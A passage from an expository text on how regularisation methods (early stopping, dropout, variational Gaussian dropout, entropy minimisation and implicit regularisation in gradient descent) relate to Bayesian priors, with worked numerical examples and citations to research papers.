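Ridge loses this advantage when the coefficients do not follow its prior. In *Risk Comparisons in Linear Regression*, Wu, Bartlett and colleagues (2025) consider random inputs and arbitrary true coefficients, with a signal that is not too large relative to the noise. They prove that early stopping's error is never more than a constant factor above ridge's, while ridge's can be worse by a power of the sample size even with the best λ. In well-measured directions, early stopping removes bias exponentially fast and ridge only polynomially. In one family of problems, with most of the signal in those directions, ridge's error falls no faster than n^−0.80, while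 early stopping achieves n^−0.89. At a million observations, these rates differ by a factor of about 3.4, ignoring constants.

*Implicit vs. explicit regularization for high-dimensional gradient descent* (2025) finds that gradient descent on a loss with the best squared penalty can be nearly efficient after long training, while optimal early stopping cannot. The two results are compatible despite sounding opposite, because this paper studies a setting where ridge is the optimal benchmark and counts the constant factors that the other comparison ignores.

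Outside least squares, early stopping matches ridge regression less closely. Wu, Bartlett and colleagues cite a theorem that, for every smooth convex loss, the lengths of the early-stopped and ridge solutions differ by a factor between 0.585 and 3.415, and their directions by at most 45 degrees. *Basic Inequalities for First-Order Optimization with Applications to Statistical Risk Analysis* (2025) gives a general method for such comparisons, including for optimisers that measure distance in other ways.

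### Dropout in linear regression

Dropout randomly sets some of a model's inputs or hidden units to zero at each training step. In the simplest case, it acts on the inputs of a linear regression, setting each to zero with probability δ and otherwise multiplying it by 1/(1 − δ), which keeps its average unchanged.

For one observation, the squared error averaged over this noise is the ordinary squared error plus the variance of the noisy prediction. An input xⱼ has variance xⱼ²δ/(1 − δ) after dropout. Summing over observations and halving gives

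½ Σᵢ (yᵢ − f(xᵢ))² + ½ (δ/(1 − δ)) Σⱼ (Σᵢ xᵢⱼ²) θⱼ²

The second term is a ridge penalty that weights each coefficient by the sum of its input's squared values. Wager, Wang and Liang (2013), in *Dropout Training as Adaptive Regularization*, describe it as ridge regression after rescaling every input to the same size. Unlike in ordinary ridge regression, changing an input from metres to centimetres therefore doesn't affect the predictions.

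The four measurements are a regression on an input that always equals 1, so the sum of squared inputs, which scales the dropout penalty, is 4. A dropout rate of δ = 1/3 gives a penalty of ½ × 2θ² and an estimate of 1.0. For a single input that always equals 1, dropout multiplies the least-squares estimate by 1 − δ at any sample size, so its implied prior also narrows as measurements accumulate.

### Priors built from the inputs

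Statisticians also build priors from the inputs on purpose. Arnold Zellner's g-prior, introduced in 1986, is a Gaussian with covariance gσ²(XᵀX)⁻¹. When it is centred on zero, the MAP estimate is the least-squares estimate multiplied by g/(1 + g). If the predictors are uncorrelated, the g-prior with g = (1 − δ)/δ is identical to dropout's prior.

Dropout and the g-prior differ when predictors are correlated, because the dropout penalty uses only the diagonal of XᵀX. For the two versions of the ridge example with nearly identical predictors, a g-prior with g = 10 gives coefficients of (1.82, 0) and (0.91, 0.91), which are as unstable as the least-squares estimates. Dropout with the matching δ of 1/11 gives about (0.95, 0.95) for both versions.

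Such a prior does not use the outcomes twice. A regression models the outcomes given the inputs, so Bayes' rule applies with every term conditional on the inputs:

p(θ|X, y) ∝ p(y|X, θ) p(θ|X)

The posterior is an ordinary conditional distribution. But a prior that depends on X implies that the inputs alone carry information about θ, which is hard to believe if the experimenter chose them.

Dropout also breaks the rule that the posterior from one batch of data becomes the prior for the next. After four readings averaging 1.5, dropout with δ = 1/3 gives the same posterior as the original prior does. If four more readings average 0.4, updating that posterior gives an estimate of 0.76. Dropout on all eight readings, which average 0.95, gives two thirds of that average, or 0.63, because its implied prior narrows as readings are added.

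### Dropout in classifiers and deep networks

The averaged loss for logistic regression is again the ordinary loss plus a penalty that does not depend on the labels. Wager and colleagues approximate the penalty by

½ (δ/(1 − δ)) Σᵢ Σⱼ pᵢ(1 − pᵢ) xᵢⱼ² θⱼ²

where pᵢ is the predicted probability for observation i. An input that is usually zero, such as a rare word in a document, incurs little penalty, and confident predictions reduce it further. In a simulation with 50 rare useful inputs and 1,000 irrelevant ones, dropout classified 73% of the examples containing a useful input correctly, against 66% for a squared penalty. Over all examples the gap was 55% to 53%. Since the penalty needs no labels, they also estimated it from unlabelled film reviews, which improved accuracy.

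Dropout's penalty does not always correspond to a proper prior. *On the Inductive Bias of Dropout* (2014) shows that the penalty can stay bounded as the weights grow and need not be convex. One example is a coin whose log-odds are the weight on a single input that is always on. Dropout multiplies the maximum likelihood log-odds by 1 − δ, so with δ = ½, eight heads in ten throws give a probability of 0.67 instead of 0.8. For the coin that landed heads three times out of three, the estimate is still infinite, because half of infinite log-odds is infinite. The penalty never exceeds δ log 2 per throw, so there is no proper posterior in this case either.

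In a network with hidden units, the penalty can also depend on the outcomes. Helmbold and Long (2016), in *Surprising properties of dropout in deep networks*, give an example with two inputs, two hidden ReLU units and every weight equal to one. For the input (1, −1) the network outputs 0, so if the target is 8, the squared error is 64. When dropout removes each input and hidden unit with probability one half, the output is sometimes 4 or 8, and the average squared error falls to 54. The dropout penalty, which is the change in average squared error, is therefore −10. With a target of 0, the penalty is +6. A prior cannot depend on the outcomes, so this penalty is not a log-prior.

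They also prove that multiplying one layer's weights by a constant and dividing another's by it leaves the dropout loss unchanged. The integral of exp(−loss) is therefore infinite for any data, because exp(−loss) is constant along paths that go to infinity. Averaging over dropout noise can still produce a recognisable penalty on the function the network computes. *Asymptotics of Stochastic Gradient Descent with Dropout Regularization in Linear Models* (2024) cites several results for networks with one hidden layer in which this penalty is the nuclear norm, the sum of a matrix's singular values.

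### Variational Gaussian dropout

Some researchers have interpreted dropout as an approximation to the whole posterior instead of its peak. Gaussian dropout multiplies each weight θ by noise with mean 1 and variance α. In 2015 Kingma and colleagues treated the noisy weight as a draw from an approximate posterior q, a Gaussian with mean θ and variance αθ². They trained q by minimising the average loss plus the Kullback–Leibler divergence from q to a prior.

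"Variational Dropout and the Local Reparameterization Trick" uses a log-uniform prior so that dropout is the only regulariser, with no additional shrinkage of the weights. This prior, p(w) proportional to 1/|w|, is flat in log |w|. It is the only prior for which the KL divergence between the approximate posterior and the prior does not depend on θ, the weights before noise is applied.

This prior matches the plain logarithmic penalty and is improper. Hron, Matthews and Ghahramani (2018), in *Variational Bayesian dropout*, prove that the posterior is also improper whenever the likelihood is continuous and nonzero at w = 0 for some weight. Standard networks meet this condition, since setting one weight to zero rarely makes the data impossible. In that case q has no proper posterior to approximate, and neither a posterior mean nor a useful MAP estimate exists. Hron and colleagues conclude that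 Bayesian arguments cannot explain why the method sets many weights to nearly zero. An earlier workshop version, *Variational Gaussian Dropout is not Bayesian* (2017), calls the Bayesian interpretation "technically flawed".

The first proposed repair truncates the prior to a wide but bounded range of |w|, much like the box for the SCAD prior. Hron and colleagues test it on a logistic regression with one weight and one observation, with input 1 and a positive label. Their formula for the posterior mean gives:

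| Allowed range of ∣w∣ | Posterior mean of w |
|---|---|
| e⁻¹⁰ to e¹⁰ | 1,101 |
| e⁻¹⁰⁰ to e⁵ | 1.4 |
| e⁻¹⁰⁰⁰ to e² | 0.006 |

As the range widens, the mean can converge to zero, to any positive number or to infinity, depending on how fast each end moves, so the choice of range is a strong assumption that the statistician has to justify.

The second repair keeps the objective but gives up its Bayesian interpretation. For a Gaussian q with mean m and variance v, the divergence term is finite up to a constant, depends only on m²/2v, and increases with it. The term therefore favours weights with small means and large variances, while the loss pushes in the opposite direction. Hron and colleagues regard this as penalised maximum likelihood, which lets the modeller multiply the divergence by any positive constant. This account is consistent with the method's good empirical results, but the uncertainties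 the method reports no longer have their usual meaning.

Gal and Ghahramani paired ordinary dropout, in which weights are either kept or zeroed, with a proper Gaussian prior. But the approximate posterior puts all its mass on a set of zero volume, so its KL divergence from the true posterior is undefined. Hron and colleagues propose using the quasi-KL divergence instead, which is the limit reached by earlier fixes that made the weights discrete or added a little noise.

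### Entropy on unlabelled data

When a classifier has a few labelled examples and many unlabelled ones, the likelihood ignores the unlabelled ones, because the probabilities of each one's possible labels add up to one. Grandvalet and Bengio (2004), in *Semi-supervised Learning by Entropy Minimization*, cite Matthias Seeger's remark that unlabelled data are useless for classification if the prior treats the distribution of inputs and the rule for labelling them as independent. To learn from unlabelled data, the modeller therefore has to assume that the distribution and the rule are connected.

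They assume that the classes are well separated, so the label is rarely ambiguous given the input. They measure ambiguity by the entropy H of the predicted label, which with two classes is 0.67 for probabilities of 0.6 and 0.4, and 0.33 for 0.9 and 0.1. If the modeller specifies only the average value of H, the least committal prior is proportional to exp(−λH). They would need a model of the inputs to compute H, so they use the average over the observed inputs instead and call the result an "empirical prior", since the data partly define it. The MAP estimate then maximises the log-likelihood of the labelled examples minus λ times the entropy on the unlabelled ones.

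Entropy cannot exceed the logarithm of the number of classes, so this penalty levels off as SCAD does, and the prior is improper if the weights are unbounded. The penalty also favours large weights, because they make predictions confident. Similarly, a rapidly varying classifier could be confident at every observed input and ambiguous in between, so Grandvalet and Bengio add a smoothness penalty. Their final formula sums the entropy instead of averaging it, so the implied prior gets stronger as unlabelled examples accumulate unless λ falls to compensate.

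They tested the method on two Gaussian classes in 50 dimensions, with 50 to 200 labelled examples and up to 100 times as many unlabelled ones. The average error was 14.1%, compared with 14.9% for logistic regression on the labelled examples alone and 10.4% with every label known. They also changed the labels so that the true boundary cut through the middle of each cluster, which made the assumption false. Cross-validation then chose λ close to zero, and the error was almost the same as without unlabelled data. In effect, the labelled examples outweighed the prior, which would have been harder if the prior had been fixed in advance.

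### When training runs to the end

Many settings of a large model's parameters often fit the training data perfectly, and the training algorithm determines which one we get. This effect is called implicit regularisation. For example, suppose an exact measurement gives θ₁ + 2θ₂ = 3. Gradient descent on the squared error, started from zero, converges to (0.6, 1.2), the solution with the smallest sum of squares. The MAP estimate under a zero-mean Gaussian prior with equal variances converges to the same solution as the measurement noise goes to zero.

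The solution that gradient descent reaches depends on the coordinates. If we write each unknown as a square, θⱼ = uⱼ², and run gradient descent on the uⱼ from a tiny equal starting value, it now ends near (0, 1.5), the non-negative solution with the smallest sum, which is the limit under a Laplace prior. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) describes the same change for matrices, where writing the unknown as a product of two factors makes gradient descent favour low-rank solutions.

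In 2017 Gunasekar and colleagues conjectured that gradient descent on such products finds the matrix with the smallest nuclear norm. A norm could serve as a penalty, and so as a log-prior. Razin and Cohen (2020), in *Implicit Regularization in Deep Learning May Not Be Explainable by Norms*, refute the idea with a two-by-two matrix whose off-diagonal entries are 1 and whose lower right entry is 0. The upper left entry, w, is missing.

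The singular values of the completed matrix are both 1 at w = 0, and about 10.1 and 0.1 at w = 10. The nuclear norm is smallest at w = 0. As w grows, every norm of the matrix grows without bound, but the matrix gets closer to having rank one.

Training fits the matrix as a product of two or more square factors. Razin and Cohen prove that the sign of the product's determinant does not change during training if the steps are infinitesimal and the factors start out balanced in size. With common random starting values, the determinant is positive half the time. A positive determinant requires w times the lower right entry to exceed the product of the off-diagonal entries, which approaches 1, so w must go to infinity as the lower right entry shrinks towards its target of 0. When that entry is 0.01, w is already about 100.

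A MAP estimate under a prior that decreases with any norm would keep w bounded. A penalty on effective rank would push w in the right direction, but it has no minimum here because the matrix approaches rank one without reaching it. If the known 0 is replaced by a small number ε, w stays finite but can still be as large as roughly 1/ε. The theorem covers only the half of starting points with a positive determinant. The nuclear norm does describe the outcome in some other cases, including diagonal matrices.

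### Work from 2025 and 2026

In *Do Neural Networks Need Gradient Descent to Generalize?*, Alexander, Ran-Milo and colleagues (2025) test whether the distribution of starting weights acts as a prior. They compare gradient descent with drawing weights at random until a draw fits the data, which amounts to sampling from the posterior. For products of matrices, they prove that as the matrices get wider, such a draw does no better on unseen data than a draw that ignores the training data. As the number of matrices grows, a draw that fits the data generalises perfectly in the limit, if the prior is a normalised Gaussian. In their experiments, gradient descent did well in both cases. So in wide models, its success does not come from the posterior under the prior they sampled from.

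Wenger, Coker and colleagues (2025), in *Variational Deep Learning via Implicit Regularization*, train a Gaussian distribution over weights on the average loss alone, starting from the prior. For linear models with more weights than observations, they prove that stochastic gradient descent selects, among the distributions that fit the data perfectly, the one closest to the prior in 2-Wasserstein distance. This distance is the smallest root-mean-square distance that probability has to move to turn one distribution into the other. Bayes' rule corresponds to a Kullback–Leibler divergence instead, and the results can differ greatly. For example, if two independent quantities have prior means of 0 and prior variances of 2 and 0.5, and their sum is exactly 3, Bayes' rule assigns most of the sum to the more uncertain quantity and gives means of 2.4 and 0.6. The Wasserstein means do not depend on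 the variances and are both 1.5.

The step size α also limits where gradient descent can converge. According to *Implicit regularization of normalized gradient descent* (2026), for a broad class of losses and almost every starting point and step size, it can only converge where the curvature is at most 2/α. A step size of 0.1 rules out minima with a curvature above 20. We could write this as a prior that is zero at sharp minima, but that prior would depend on the training data, because the curvature does.

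The outcome may also depend on when training stops, because a preference for low rank can appear during only part of the run. *Stability of Low-Rank Implicit Regularization in Perturbed Deep Matrix Factorization* (2026) studies an interval during training in which the product of matrices has low rank, and how noise in the target affects whether and when that interval occurs.
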